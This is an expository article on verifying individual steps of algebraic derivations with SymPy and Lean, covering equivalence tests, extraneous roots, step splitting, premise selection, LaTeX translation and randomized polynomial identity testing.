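# Checking algebraic steps with computer algebra and proof assistants

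## What the two kinds of tool do

A derivation is a sequence of mathematical lines, each meant to follow from earlier ones. Each step in it consists of premises, which are earlier lines or given facts, and the line concluded from them. A wrong step leaves every later line that depends on it unsupported, even if the final answer happens to be right. Two kinds of software can check steps one at a time. Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas symbolically, and proof assistants check formal proofs inference by inference.

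Suppose one line of a derivation replaces (a + b)³ with a³ + b³. The correct expansion is a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³, so the line omits 3a²b + 3ab², which equals 3ab(a + b). When a = b = 1, for example, (a + b)³ is 8 but a³ + b³ is 2. The error is easy to miss because the line resembles two true rules, 3(a + b) = 3a + 3b and (ab)³ = a³b³. Testing an easy case such as b = 0 doesn't reveal it, since the two expressions are equal whenever a = 0, b = 0 or a = −b. The missing terms are also hard to notice in a full page of working, where longer expressions stand in for a and b.

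Even expert readers can miss mistakes. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, collected errors by highly regarded mathematicians, some of which nobody noticed until many years after publication. Because Brent deliberately left out schoolroom slips, the collection doesn't show how often experts miss a dropped term.

A language model used as a critic, to find mistakes in a solution, also has weaknesses. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) observes that models often state their mistakes confidently, which makes the mistakes hard to spot. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) notes that such a critic has the same difficulty with complex calculation as the model it checks. Critics also do worse on harder material. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a leading model for scoring individual steps fell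 from 78.3 on an older test to 37.3 on solutions to recent, open-ended problems.

That system is now old, but the gap had not closed by October 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in reference solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked people and models to grade the results. Two human graders agreed with each other more closely than any language model in the study agreed with the human grades. The planted errors included unjustified lemmas and imprecise notation, so the result is more about careful reading in general than about algebra. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a related problem, flawed proofs that present false mathematical facts in a rigorous-looking format. That format does not affect a computation on the formula itself, because the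 computation does not use the surrounding prose.

### Computer algebra systems

SymPy is a free computer algebra system written in Python. The program stores every formula as a tree, as *SymPy* (2017) explains. The tree for (a + b)³ has a power at the top, with one branch for the number 3 and another for an addition, which itself branches into a and b. Every symbolic operation takes trees as input and returns trees. The command `expand`, for instance, turns the power at the top into an addition of four products, which makes the missing terms visible.

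In SymPy, Python's equality operator, `==`, compares the expressions' trees rather than their mathematical values, so it returns False for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. An equivalence test is a computation that tries to determine whether two expressions are mathematically equal. A common test subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the result. For the faulty line above, the difference is 3a²b + 3ab², which is not zero for every a and b.

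SymPy's output is another tree, without a proof that a separate program could check, so trusting the answer means trusting every routine that helped produce it. Some of these routines have mathematical guarantees. For example, `factor` always splits a polynomial with rational coefficients into factors that cannot be split further. The general `simplify` command instead uses a collection of heuristics, because "simpler" has no exact mathematical definition. Both commands rely on a large body of code that covers topics from polynomials and integrals to quantum mechanics and had more than 500 contributors when its developers described it.

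Large computer algebra systems have given wrong results. *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013) recounts how three mathematicians got completely wrong results from Mathematica, a commercial system. Their computations involved only exact whole numbers, some with about ten thousand digits, and polynomials of degree 60 at most, so rounding could not have caused the errors. They could not inspect the program to find the cause because its source code is closed. *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) makes the broader complaint that users of computer algebra have no formal safeguards, and that the errors that do occur are obscure and hard to trace.

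*Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) contains a sensible reply to this. A mathematician who had used the open system Sage in a proof notes that the proof depended on only a few small parts of it, and attributes nearly all the trouble in practice to human errors in programming, typing input and reading output. That emphasis seems right for a step like the cube above. Expanding polynomials is about the most heavily used function of a computer algebra system, so a hidden bug there is much less likely than a mistyped exponent. Bugs are a more serious worry for definite integrals and special functions, where the code is more intricate and fewer people use it.

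### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every inference. Lean is a widely used one. In Lean, the correct expansion of the cube looks like this:

```
theorem cube_expansion (a b : ℝ) :
    (a + b)^3 = a^3 + 3*a^2*b + 3*a*b^2 + b^3 := by
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which declares a and b to be real numbers and gives the equation. The word `ring` is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof automatically. Here it builds the whole proof, which is a longer expression in Lean's minimal core language. This expression does not appear on the screen, and few users ever read one. The last component, a small program called the kernel, checks whether the expression proves the statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative project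 in Lean, calls the kernel the smallest and most trusted piece of the system.

The division of labour matters because finding a proof is hard and checking one is comparatively easy. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare it with cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. Here, a certificate is data that an untrusted program finds and that makes a claim easy for a trusted program to check. A Lean proof can come from a person, a tactic or a language model, and the search for it can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. Lean's reference manual lists unintentional bugs in tactics among the problems this check protects against. The design is older than Lean. The manual for Rocq, another proof assistant, describes the same separation and gives its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the code that users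 must trust to be small and clearly separated from the rest.

The main contrast with computer algebra is that a bug in `ring` gives the user an error message or, at worst, no proof of a true statement, while a bug in `expand` gives the user a wrong formula.

Kernels are programs too, and they can have bugs. Lean's release notes for July 2026 report a fix for a flaw that could have let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem. Such flaws are rare, and an algebra step written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger one. Bugs can be caught by checking the same proof with several kernels, written separately in different programming languages, because a disagreement between them reveals a bug. People used this method on a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in late 2026. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports that one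 reviewer ran an independent kernel written in Rust over almost 1.5 million declarations and found no error.

A kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one somebody wanted proved. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviewed any proof. People reviewed only whether the proof had passed the check and whether the statement was the intended one. For someone checking a written derivation, almost all the remaining risk is that the statement proved is not the intended one.

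### From the written line to a formal one

Before either kind of tool can check a page of mathematics, someone has to translate it into SymPy expressions or Lean statements and fill in details that written mathematics leaves out. For example, the line (a + b)³ = a³ + b³ does not specify what a and b are. It is false for real numbers but true in arithmetic modulo 3, where every multiple of 3 counts as zero, so the missing terms 3a²b + 3ab² vanish. Lean requires the writer to specify what kind of number is meant, as the symbol ℝ does in the theorem above. SymPy treats every symbol as a complex number unless told otherwise.

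The equals sign is ambiguous as well. In a derivation it may claim that two expressions always agree, define a new symbol, or set a condition that an unknown must satisfy. The checker that Elimelech and colleagues built uses simple text patterns to pick equations out of a model's answer and passes them to SymPy. It has to skip a line such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which is true for only one value of x and isn't meant as an identity. It therefore ignores equations whose two sides contain different variables or that have a lone symbol on one side. These rules are guesses about the writer's intention, and they discard some claims that SymPy could have checked. Zhou and Zhang use a language model for the same job. It rewrites the whole solution in a formal language they designed before SymPy and other tools are used.

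Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language, and today a language model usually does it. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to single steps. The old line becomes a premise of a Lean theorem and the new line its conclusion. In one example, a shirt is on sale for $14.40, which is 60% off the original price, and the step to check reads "So, the original price of the shirt was $36." The system produced a theorem with two premises, that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price. The theorem's conclusion is that the original price is 36, and Lean accepted a proof of the theorem.

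The phrase "60% off" never reaches the kernel, because the translating model has already turned it into multiplication by 0.4. If the model had written 0.6 by mistake, the correct step would have become a false statement with no proof, and a derivation that made the same mistake and arrived at $24 would have been proved. A check is therefore useful only to the extent that the translation is faithful, meaning that the formal statement has exactly the same content as the written step.

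### Verdicts and errors

A checker can return three verdicts on a step. "Pass" means it confirmed the step by its own standard. "Refuted" means it found the step to be false, for example through a counterexample like a = b = 1 for the cube. "Inconclusive" means it could do neither. The checker's coverage is the share of steps that get a definite verdict, either pass or refuted. Researchers use their own labels, which correspond roughly as follows. SymPy's *Development Tips*, a page for the system's developers, recommends the command in the second column to test whether the difference of two expressions is zero.

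| Verdict | SymPy's `equals(0)` | Elimelech and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | True | holds | statement proved |
| Refuted | False | fails | (no such state) |
| Inconclusive | None | not evaluable; timeout | translation failed; no proof found |

A pass is stronger evidence in some columns than in others. For Elimelech and colleagues, "holds" means the two sides agreed numerically at the values the program tried, which is good evidence but not proof. For Liu and colleagues, it means Lean accepted a proof of the translated statement.

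When a prover finds no proof, the step may be wrong, but the translator may also have garbled a correct step, or the prover may have run out of attempts on a true statement. Treating every failed search as a refutation will therefore reject many correct steps. To refute a step in Lean, someone has to prove that it is false.

A checker can make a false pass, which is accepting a wrong step, or a false alarm, which is rejecting a correct one. These error rates mean little without the checker's coverage, the share of steps it either accepts or rejects, because a checker that always answered "inconclusive" would make no errors but be useless.

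For an evaluator who uses the checker to decide what to read, a false pass is worse than a false alarm. Suppose a derivation has 200 steps, one of them wrong, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones (both rates are invented for illustration). The evaluator will review about ten correct steps unnecessarily, which might take half an hour. But the mistake has a one in ten chance of passing, and then nobody will look at it again. Lean's Kernel Arena page similarly ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, and only then by how many valid ones they reject. False alarms still matter, because an evaluator who has seen forty in a row will probably dismiss the next flag even if it marks a real mistake.

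False alarms do more harm when a checker's verdict takes effect before anyone reviews it. If a teacher lets the checker deduct marks, students will lose marks for correct steps, and someone who compares language models by its verdicts will underrate a model whose notation the translator handles badly. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* guards against false alarms by examining every flagged step a second time before confirming the flag.

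Automatic correction makes false alarms even more harmful. When a step gets a "fails" verdict, the system of Elimelech and colleagues interrupts the model mid-answer, deletes what it wrote after the flagged line and tells it to redo the step. If the line was right, the model has been told that correct work is wrong. This is a good reason for their rule that only "fails" triggers an interruption, while a timeout or an expression that SymPy cannot evaluate does not. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a system that split problems into parts and checked them with SymPy. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the plain language model solved all 20 each time. The paper attributes the failures mainly to the splitting, and the checker did catch a wrong discriminant, so false alarms explain at most part of the gap. A false pass does less harm in such a loop than it does to a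 reader, since the model continues as it would have with no checker.

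## Splitting a derivation into steps and stating what each claims

Some false alarms occur because a checker tests a claim the writer did not make. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates written proofs into Lean. The system flagged this line in one proof: 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ = (a² − b²)(a − b). The left side is three times the right, so the line is false as an identity. But if the writer had been solving 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ = 0 and had replaced it with (a² − b²)(a − b) = 0, dropping the 3 would have been correct, because the two equations have the same solutions.

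### Six kinds of claim

Most steps in an algebraic derivation make one of six claims, and each has its own kind of counterexample.

| Claim | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two expressions are equal | (x + 1)² becomes x² + 2x + 1 | A value of x at which they differ |
| One equation implies another | x = 3, so x² = 9 | A solution of the first that fails the second |
| Two equations have the same solutions | 2x = 6 becomes x = 3 | A solution of either that fails the other |
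| A line follows from several earlier lines | a + b = 5 and a − b = 1, so a = 3 | Values that satisfy every premise but not the conclusion |
| An inequality is preserved | −2x < 6, so x > −3 | A number that satisfies the first but not the second |
| A derivative or integral is right | The integral of 2x is x² + C | A point where the answer's derivative differs from 2x |

The wording around a formula can suggest the wrong kind of claim. One proof that Cabral and colleagues examined contains the phrase "we get", followed by (r√3/2)² + (r/2 − 1)² = 1. The left side expands to r² − r + 1, so the line is an equation to solve, and the writer needed the solution r = 1. But "we get" makes it sound like the result of a calculation, true for every r. A checker that read it as an identity would refute it with r = 2.

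The distinction also affects which operations are allowed. Differentiating both sides is valid when two expressions agree everywhere, but not for an equation like x² = 3x, which holds only at x = 0 and x = 3. Differentiating it gives 2x = 3, which neither solution satisfies.

Two correct answers to an indefinite integral can differ by a constant. The integral of 2(x + 1) can be written as x² + 2x or as (x + 1)², and subtracting the second from the first leaves −1. A checker that requires the difference to be zero would therefore reject a correct answer. It should instead differentiate the answer and compare the result with the integrand. This test ignores the constant, so if a later step fixes the constant from a starting value, that step needs a separate check.

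Whether an inequality step is acceptable depends on its purpose. "x > 3, so x > 2" is a valid implication and may be enough for an estimate, but in solving for x it adds values that are not solutions.

A single step can also combine two kinds of claim. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the checker must decide whether f(x) < 0 implies x² < y, where f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1. The system first factors f(x) with SymPy, which is a claim that two expressions are equal. It then passes the rest to Z3, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Z3 finds that x² − y + 1 < 0 and x² ≥ y cannot both hold, so the system accepts the step.

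The step is false as printed. At x = y = 0, f(x) is −2, but x² is not less than y. The printed factorization, (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), has the wrong last sign, and its second factor should be x² − y − 1. Z3's result is correct for the inequality it received. This may be only a misprint, but it is a good reason to test the original claim at a few points even when every later part of the check succeeds.

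### Extraneous and lost roots

To solve √(2x + 3) = x, a writer usually squares both sides. This gives 2x + 3 = x², or x² − 2x − 3 = 0, which factors as (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0. The candidates are x = 3 and x = −1. Substituting 3 into the original equation gives √9 = 3, which is true, but substituting −1 gives √1 = −1, which is false. So −1 is an extraneous root, one that solves the squared equation but not the original.

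A step can also lose solutions. Dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 but loses the solution x = 0.

One equation implies another exactly when every solution of the first also solves the second. The squaring step passes this test because the original equation's only solution, 3, also solves the squared equation. The division step fails because 0 solves the equation before the division but not after it. A test of implication therefore detects the lost root but misses the extraneous one, while a test of whether the two equations have the same solutions detects both. Neither test suits every derivation. Implication is enough for someone deriving a consequence of a known formula, but someone who writes "the solutions are 3 and −1" is claiming that the original and final equations have the same solutions.

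*Reasoning by equivalence* (Sangwin, 2019) gives the general rule. Applying the same function to two equal sides keeps them equal, so the implication always holds. The step is reversible when the function is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Squaring turns both 1 and −1 into 1, which is how it introduced the extra solution x = −1 above. Squaring is injective on non-negative numbers, so if the derivation had already established x ≥ 0, the squared equation would have had the same solutions as the original. Multiplying by a is injective only if a is not zero.

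Checking that every expression is defined would not have removed the extraneous root, since √(2x + 3) is defined at −1. Sangwin gave 175 engineering students a similar problem on paper, √(3x + 4) = 2 + √(x + 2). Squaring twice gives 7 and −1, and both square roots are defined at both values, but only 7 is a solution. Of the 85 students who solved it this way, 24 checked their answers in the original equation. Hardly any wrote "implies" or "if and only if" between lines, so a checker usually has to infer the intended connection from how the writer uses the result.

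For a solution that squares and then discards a root, the claims could be set out like this:

1. The original equation implies the squared one.
2. The squared equation has the solutions 3 and −1.
3. The original equation, together with "x = 3 or x = −1", implies x = 3.
4. x = 3 satisfies the original equation.

The third claim has two premises, so a checker that used only the previous line would reject it. *OPV* (2025), which uses a language model as the checker, addresses the same problem by instructing the model to consider the whole solution, because a step can look wrong until a later one discards an extraneous root.

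### Step checkers for students

Developers of teaching software faced these questions before anyone was checking language models. *CheckMySteps* (Skycak, 2019) describes a web app built on SymPy that compares each line a student types with the line before. If the lines are expressions, the app runs the usual subtract-and-simplify test. When a step fails, it substitutes small whole numbers until it finds one that makes the difference nonzero, and shows that number to the student. If the lines are equations, the app solves both and requires identical solution sets. A counterexample is then a number in only one of the sets.

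The app also guesses at the cause of an error. If 0 was a solution of the old line but not the new one, it warns the student about dividing by a variable. If 0 is a solution of only the new line, it warns about multiplying by a variable. These rules check only for 0, so if a student divides (x − 1)² = 2(x − 1) by x − 1 and loses the solution x = 1, the app would reject the step without giving that explanation. Some equations take SymPy so long to solve that the app times out. Skycak considers this harmless for school homework, but it would matter much more for a research derivation.

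Sangwin developed a similar feature for STACK, an online system for assessing mathematics. Sangwin defines a correct argument as a list of lines that are all equivalent. STACK's *The mathematics of equivalence reasoning* lists the marks the system can put between lines. Besides "equivalent" and "not equivalent", these include one-way arrows for cases where one solution set lies inside the other, and a "same roots" mark for pairs such as (x − 3)³ = 0 and x = 3, where the second line no longer shows that the root is repeated.

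Whether two equations count as equivalent depends on which numbers are allowed. STACK's *Reasoning by equivalence* explains that x³ = 1 and x = 1 are equivalent if the teacher chooses real numbers, but x³ = 1 has two more solutions among the complex numbers. Another setting treats every variable as positive, which lets STACK accept squaring both sides. Without that setting, students cannot square, take square roots or cancel a term that might be zero, a restriction that the documentation says will take some getting used to. In one student's attempt at the square-root problem, STACK flagged three steps. Two were squarings, which are valid as implications. The third flag was more justified, since the student had dropped a root without giving a reason.

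Requiring equivalence can also let bad reasoning through. Sangwin gives this example:

- x² − 6x + 9 = 0
- (x − 5)(x − 1) = −2 × 2
- x − 5 = −2 or x − 1 = 2
- x = 3

Every line has the single solution 3, so every step passes. The step from the second line to the third is still invalid, because two equal products need not have any equal factors. Sangwin says such examples are surprisingly hard to find, and accepting them is probably tolerable in a checker meant to catch algebra slips.

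Large jumps are a more common difficulty. When Sangwin tried STACK on a calculus course, 33 of about 477 students who gave valid answers typed only the question and the final answer, x = 7. The two lines are equivalent, and STACK doesn't measure how big a step is. A teacher can require a particular intermediate line, such as log₅(5²) on the way from log₅(25) to 2, but someone checking an unfamiliar derivation doesn't know in advance which lines to require.

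### Cutting the text into steps

Students using these systems type one line at a time, so the software knows where each step begins. Ordinary mathematical prose doesn't mark these boundaries, and *TRACES* (2026) notes that researchers do not agree on what a step is. Cabral and colleagues point out that 1 + 13 + 5 = 14 + 5 = 19 could be one step or two. Treating it as two is better for locating an error, since each equality is a separate claim.

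The simplest method is to split the text at punctuation or line breaks. Liu and colleagues used full stops and line breaks, but this sometimes broke sentences at decimal points, so a price of $14.40 would break into "$14" and "40". The rule also produced fragments too small to check. Splitting at blank lines avoids the decimal problem, but the result depends on how a model lays out its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), one blank-line rule led to the exclusion of 0% to 14% of steps, depending on which of four models wrote them.

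Liu and colleagues preferred to split solutions with a language model, after showing it examples from solutions that people had divided by hand. They told the model not to change the text, even where the answer is wrong. A model that tidied up the wording might correct the error the checker was meant to find. A program can enforce the ban on changes by joining the pieces and comparing the result with the original. If the model's output is not in the required format, the system splits the text at punctuation instead.

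*CoTJudger* (2026) also reduces the risk by using rules to split the solution and number the pieces. A language model then outputs only the numbers of the pieces to merge or split further, so it never rewrites the solution. Some editing may still be worthwhile, since *StepProof* (2025), which checks proofs sentence by sentence, did better after people made small changes to the proofs to suit the method. If the purpose is to judge the original derivation, someone should review those changes as part of the check.

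A third method is to record the rule behind each step. The Physics Derivation Graph, a project that stores derivations in this form, has a rule called "multiply both sides by". In the project's *a single step fully verified using SymPy and Lean* (2025), a short Python function takes the old equation, the multiplier and the new equation. It multiplies each side of the old equation by the multiplier, subtracts the corresponding side of the new one, and returns "valid" if SymPy simplifies both differences to zero. The same function works for any equation without having to solve it. Recording the rule would also expose Sangwin's nonsense step, because no rule of algebra justifies it.

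But a step can apply a rule correctly and still change the solutions. If the old equation is x² = 3x, the multiplier is 1/x and the new equation is x = 3, both differences are zero and the function returns "valid", although the step has lost the solution x = 0. Each named rule therefore needs its own conditions. Named rules also require someone to label every step, and experienced writers often combine several rules in one line.

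### Choosing the premises

Once the text is split into steps, the checker needs a list of the earlier lines that each conclusion depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier lines sufficient to verify it, so the step can't be verified if any one of them is removed.

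Zhou and Zhang represent these links as a solution graph. Each statement is a node, with an arrow to it from every statement it directly follows from. In almost all the solutions they formalized, no conclusion had more than four premises. Within this limit, checking a derivation with 100 conclusions means giving the checker at most 400 statements in total, compared with 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050, if each check included everything up to that point. They formalized mostly short solutions to set problems, and a long research derivation may well have steps that need more premises.

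If a premise is missing, the checker may reject a correct step and return a counterexample that looks convincing. Suppose a derivation has a + b = 5 and a − b = 1 and concludes a = 3. Given only the first equation, a checker can return a = 1 and b = 4, which satisfy a + b = 5 but violate the omitted premise a − b = 1. Substituting a counterexample into the earlier lines before reporting it would catch many such mistakes.

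The missing premise may be a remark rather than an equation. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* observes that a bare assertion such as a = b depends on conditions in the surrounding text. For example, "Let n be a positive integer" might appear once, on the first page, and apply to everything after it. Other assumptions apply only to part of a proof, as when one case begins "suppose k is even" and the premise covers only the steps inside that case. Zhou and Zhang's formal language marks assumptions separately from facts for this reason.

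Errors are harder for a language model acting as critic to find when it is given every earlier line instead of only the premises a step uses. Mukherjee and colleagues tested models from 2024 on school and competition problems, and in most comparisons accuracy rose when the model saw only the premises, typically by 6 to 16 percentage points. The models caught more wrong steps but also wrongly flagged some more correct ones. Leaving out a premise is still worse than including an unnecessary line. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the better models at identifying premises, found about 97% of the true ones, but between a fifth and a third of the lines it listed were unnecessary.

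With a theorem prover, extra premises can hide an error. Cabral and colleagues give the example of an arithmetic sequence with a₁ = 5 and a₃ = 11. The written proof finds the common difference, d = 3, and uses it to get a₅ = 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. When the prover had every earlier line available, it proved a₅ = 17 from the given values and the general formula, without using the line d = 3. Suppose the writer had wrongly found d = 2 and still written a₅ = 17. The premises the writer used would give a₅ = 13, so the step is wrong, but a prover that could use every earlier line would accept it.

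Worse, an earlier mistake can make the premises contradict each other, and in ordinary logic, which Lean follows, any statement follows from a contradiction. If a derivation contains a + b = 5, a = 2 and, by mistake, b = 4, a prover given all three lines can prove any later line, including 1 = 0.

Zhou and Zhang sometimes remove a premise that follows from another one. If line 2 follows from line 1, and line 3 rests on both, they check whether line 1 alone implies line 3. This statement is stronger because it assumes less, but checking it no longer shows whether the writer used line 2 correctly. For finding algebra errors, it seems better to keep the writer's premises. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) makes them easy to inspect by requiring each earlier result to appear by name among the hypotheses of the new Lean statement.

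Even when a step is checked with the right premises, a pass means only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. In the arithmetic sequence, a writer who wrongly finds d = 2 and then concludes a₅ = 13 has made only one mistake, because the second step follows from the first. Mukherjee and colleagues call a valid step built on a wrong premise an accumulation error. Their method follows the links between steps to find every such error, which shows the evaluator where the original mistake is and which later lines depend on it.

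## Testing whether two expressions are equal with computer algebra

Many steps are claims that one expression equals another. A program can check such a claim by translating both sides into SymPy and applying the subtract-and-simplify test described earlier. If the difference does not reduce to zero, the program can substitute numbers for the variables and look for values at which the two sides differ. Each stage can go wrong, and a translation error often looks the same as an error in the original algebra.

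### From LaTeX to SymPy

Most derivations reach a checker as LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians and language models use for formulas. LaTeX specifies how a formula looks, and the same notation can have several meanings. The letter i may be the imaginary unit or an integer index. The expression f(x + 1) means f applied to x + 1 if f is a function, but f times x + 1 if f is a number. Writers also put words next to formulas. Given "x² for x > 0", a translator has to separate the expression from the condition and keep the condition in case the step depends on it.

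In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) translated a large set of formulas for use in Mathematica and in Maple, another commercial system. The formulas came from an online reference run by NIST, the US standards agency. This library is unusually easy to translate because its editors use a separate LaTeX command for each special function, so a program doesn't have to guess whether J means a Bessel function or a variable. The researchers also excluded lines with ellipses or approximations. Even so, their translator handled only about 71% of the remaining test cases for Mathematica and 62% for Maple, mostly because it had no equivalent for some functions.

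Other failures occurred because the notation leaves out information. In ζ′(s, a), the prime means a derivative but doesn't show whether it is with respect to s or a. The team went through the library's uses of the prime and recorded the right variable for each function. Sums have no closing bracket, so the translator also needed a rule for where each one ends. In Σ c + n² + N, where n is the index, the rule includes c in the sum because it comes first and n² because it contains n, but excludes N. Such rules suit one carefully edited reference work and may fail on another writer's notation.

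A wrong translation can also make a test pass. One formula in the library omitted the argument of a function f, so the translator treated f as a variable, and the equation passed both the symbolic and numerical tests. This error is especially dangerous with derivatives, because if a program takes f to be a constant, every derivative of f becomes zero and an equation between such derivatives becomes 0 = 0.

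The comparison exposed errors in both the library and the software. *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions* (2019), which describes an earlier round of the project, reports a wrong sign in one of the library's formulas and a missing comma in a condition. In the same round, the researchers found that Maple 2016's `simplify` command returned 0 for a nonzero expression. Maple's maker confirmed the bug, which would produce a false pass in an equivalence test. The later study found that Mathematica evaluated one integral to J₀(|z|), which is right only for real z, instead of J₀(z), which is right for every complex z. The command that the researchers used to remove such conditions only hid the restriction to real z, so a comparison at complex values would have given a false alarm.

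SymPy's own LaTeX parser, `parse_latex`, follows fixed rules. A language model can handle more varied notation and use the surrounding text to interpret symbols such as `i`. But it might silently correct the writer's error, as it might when splitting the text into steps. The fixed parser also makes mistakes, but it makes the same mistake on the same input every time, so someone can find and correct the faulty rule.

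*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026), a test of language models on integrals, limits and similar problems, ran a fixed parser first and used a language model to translate only the answers on which the parser failed, about 9% of them. The model received the final LaTeX expression without the reasoning that led to it, and it never judged whether the answer was right. It therefore had little opportunity to correct the mathematics, but it also lacked context that might settle an ambiguous symbol. For a derivation that matters, it seems worth converting the SymPy expression back into ordinary notation and comparing it with the original line.

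Some translation errors are invisible even then. SymPy treats a symbol declared positive as different from an undeclared symbol with the same name. If the two sides come from separate translations with different declarations, x − x does not cancel. Decimals cause a similar problem because the computer stores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 only approximately. In SymPy, 0.1x + 0.2x − 0.3x leaves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷x. A translator can avoid this by writing the decimals as fractions.

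### Reducing the difference to zero

For polynomials with rational coefficients, this test always gives the right answer. Expanding a polynomial and collecting like terms produces a standard form, with one coefficient for each combination of powers. Two polynomials are equal for all real values of their variables exactly when these coefficients match. SymPy therefore settles the example of the cube from earlier:

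```
from sympy import symbols, expand
a, b = symbols('a b')
expand((a + b)**3 - (a**3 + b**3))
# 3*a**2*b + 3*a*b**2
```

Both coefficients are 3, not zero, so the two sides are different polynomials, and the checker can refute the step without trying any numbers.

The same method extends to rational functions, which are fractions of polynomials. The difference p/q − r/s equals (ps − rq)/(qs), which is zero exactly when ps − rq is zero. For (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1, the numerator is x² − 1 − (x + 1)(x − 1), which expands to zero. The two expressions are therefore equal as rational functions, although the fraction has no value at x = 1. Such exceptions are covered in the next section. SymPy's `cancel` does this computation. For polynomials and rational functions, `expand` and `cancel` are better choices than `simplify`, which is heuristic.

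No standard form covers every expression with roots, logarithms and trigonometric functions, and `simplify` can miss equalities that a student could prove. Shalyt and colleagues wrote five complicated expressions that all equal 1, and SymPy failed to reduce two of them. One was sinh(log(u + √(u² + 1)))/u, where u = Qx. It equals 1 because its numerator is u. If w = u + √(u² + 1), then 1/w = √(u² + 1) − u, so sinh(log w) = (w − 1/w)/2 = u. The other was a disguised form of the addition formula for tangents.

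Failures are much more common with special functions. In the study by Greiner-Petter and colleagues, Mathematica verified 1,235 of 4,713 translated test cases (26.2%) by simplification, and Maple verified almost the same share. The library's formulas have been edited for years and nearly all are correct, yet a checker that rejected everything it could not simplify would have rejected about three quarters of the test cases. Giving the software more information doesn't always help; when the researchers added further assumptions about the variables, fewer simplifications succeeded.

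Better software could raise these figures, but no program can handle every case. Richardson proved this in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968) for expressions built from the variable x, the rational numbers, π, ln 2, eˣ, sin x and |x| by adding, subtracting, multiplying and substituting one expression into another. No algorithm can correctly determine for every such expression whether it is zero for all real x.

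The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This fact turns questions about whole-number solutions of equations, which no algorithm can answer in general, into questions about functions of real numbers. Without the absolute value, the result is that no algorithm can always determine whether an expression A is non-negative everywhere. But A is non-negative everywhere exactly when |A| − A is zero everywhere, so a perfect test for zero would answer that question too. Leaving |x| out of the list would not help a checker that allows square roots, because √(x²) equals |x| for real x.

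The theorem rules out a single method that works for all of these expressions. It does not make any particular identity impossible to prove, and it does not apply to polynomials. In principle, a checker can always refute a false equality of this kind, but it cannot always confirm a true one. Every expression in Richardson's class is continuous, so if two of them differ anywhere, they differ at some rational number. A program that evaluates both at more and more rational numbers, with increasing precision, will eventually find one where they differ. If the expressions are equal everywhere, the search never ends.

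### Random values for polynomials

Expansion can be slow even when it gives an exact answer. Expanding (a + b + c + d + e)⁴⁰ produces 135,751 terms, but evaluating the original expression at one choice of whole numbers takes only four additions and one power. If two expressions have different values at that choice, they are not equal. Different polynomials can also have the same value there, so interpreting a match requires knowing how likely that is.

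The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives an upper limit. Let P be a polynomial that is not zero, let d be its total degree, which is the largest sum of powers in any term, and let S be a finite set of numbers. If the checker picks a value for each variable independently and uniformly at random from S, then

the probability that P is zero at the chosen values ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is how many numbers S contains.

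For (a + b)³ and a³ + b³, the difference P is 3a²b + 3ab², which has total degree 3. If the checker draws a and b from the whole numbers 0 to 999, then |S| is 1,000 and the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The bound follows from writing P as a polynomial in a, (3b)a² + (3b²)a. The coefficient 3b is zero only when b = 0, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. For any other b, P is a quadratic in a, so at most 2 of the 1,000 values of a make it zero. The total chance that P is zero is therefore at most 3 in 1,000. The general proof applies the same argument to one variable after another.

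The true chance of a false pass is slightly lower. The two sides agree only when a = 0, b = 0 or a = −b. Among the million possible pairs, 1,000 have a = 0 and 1,000 have b = 0, with (0, 0) counted twice. Neither number can be negative, so a = −b adds no new pairs. That leaves 1,999 pairs, or about 0.2%. If the checker drew from −499 to 500 instead, a = −b would add more pairs and raise the chance to 0.2997%, almost exactly the bound.

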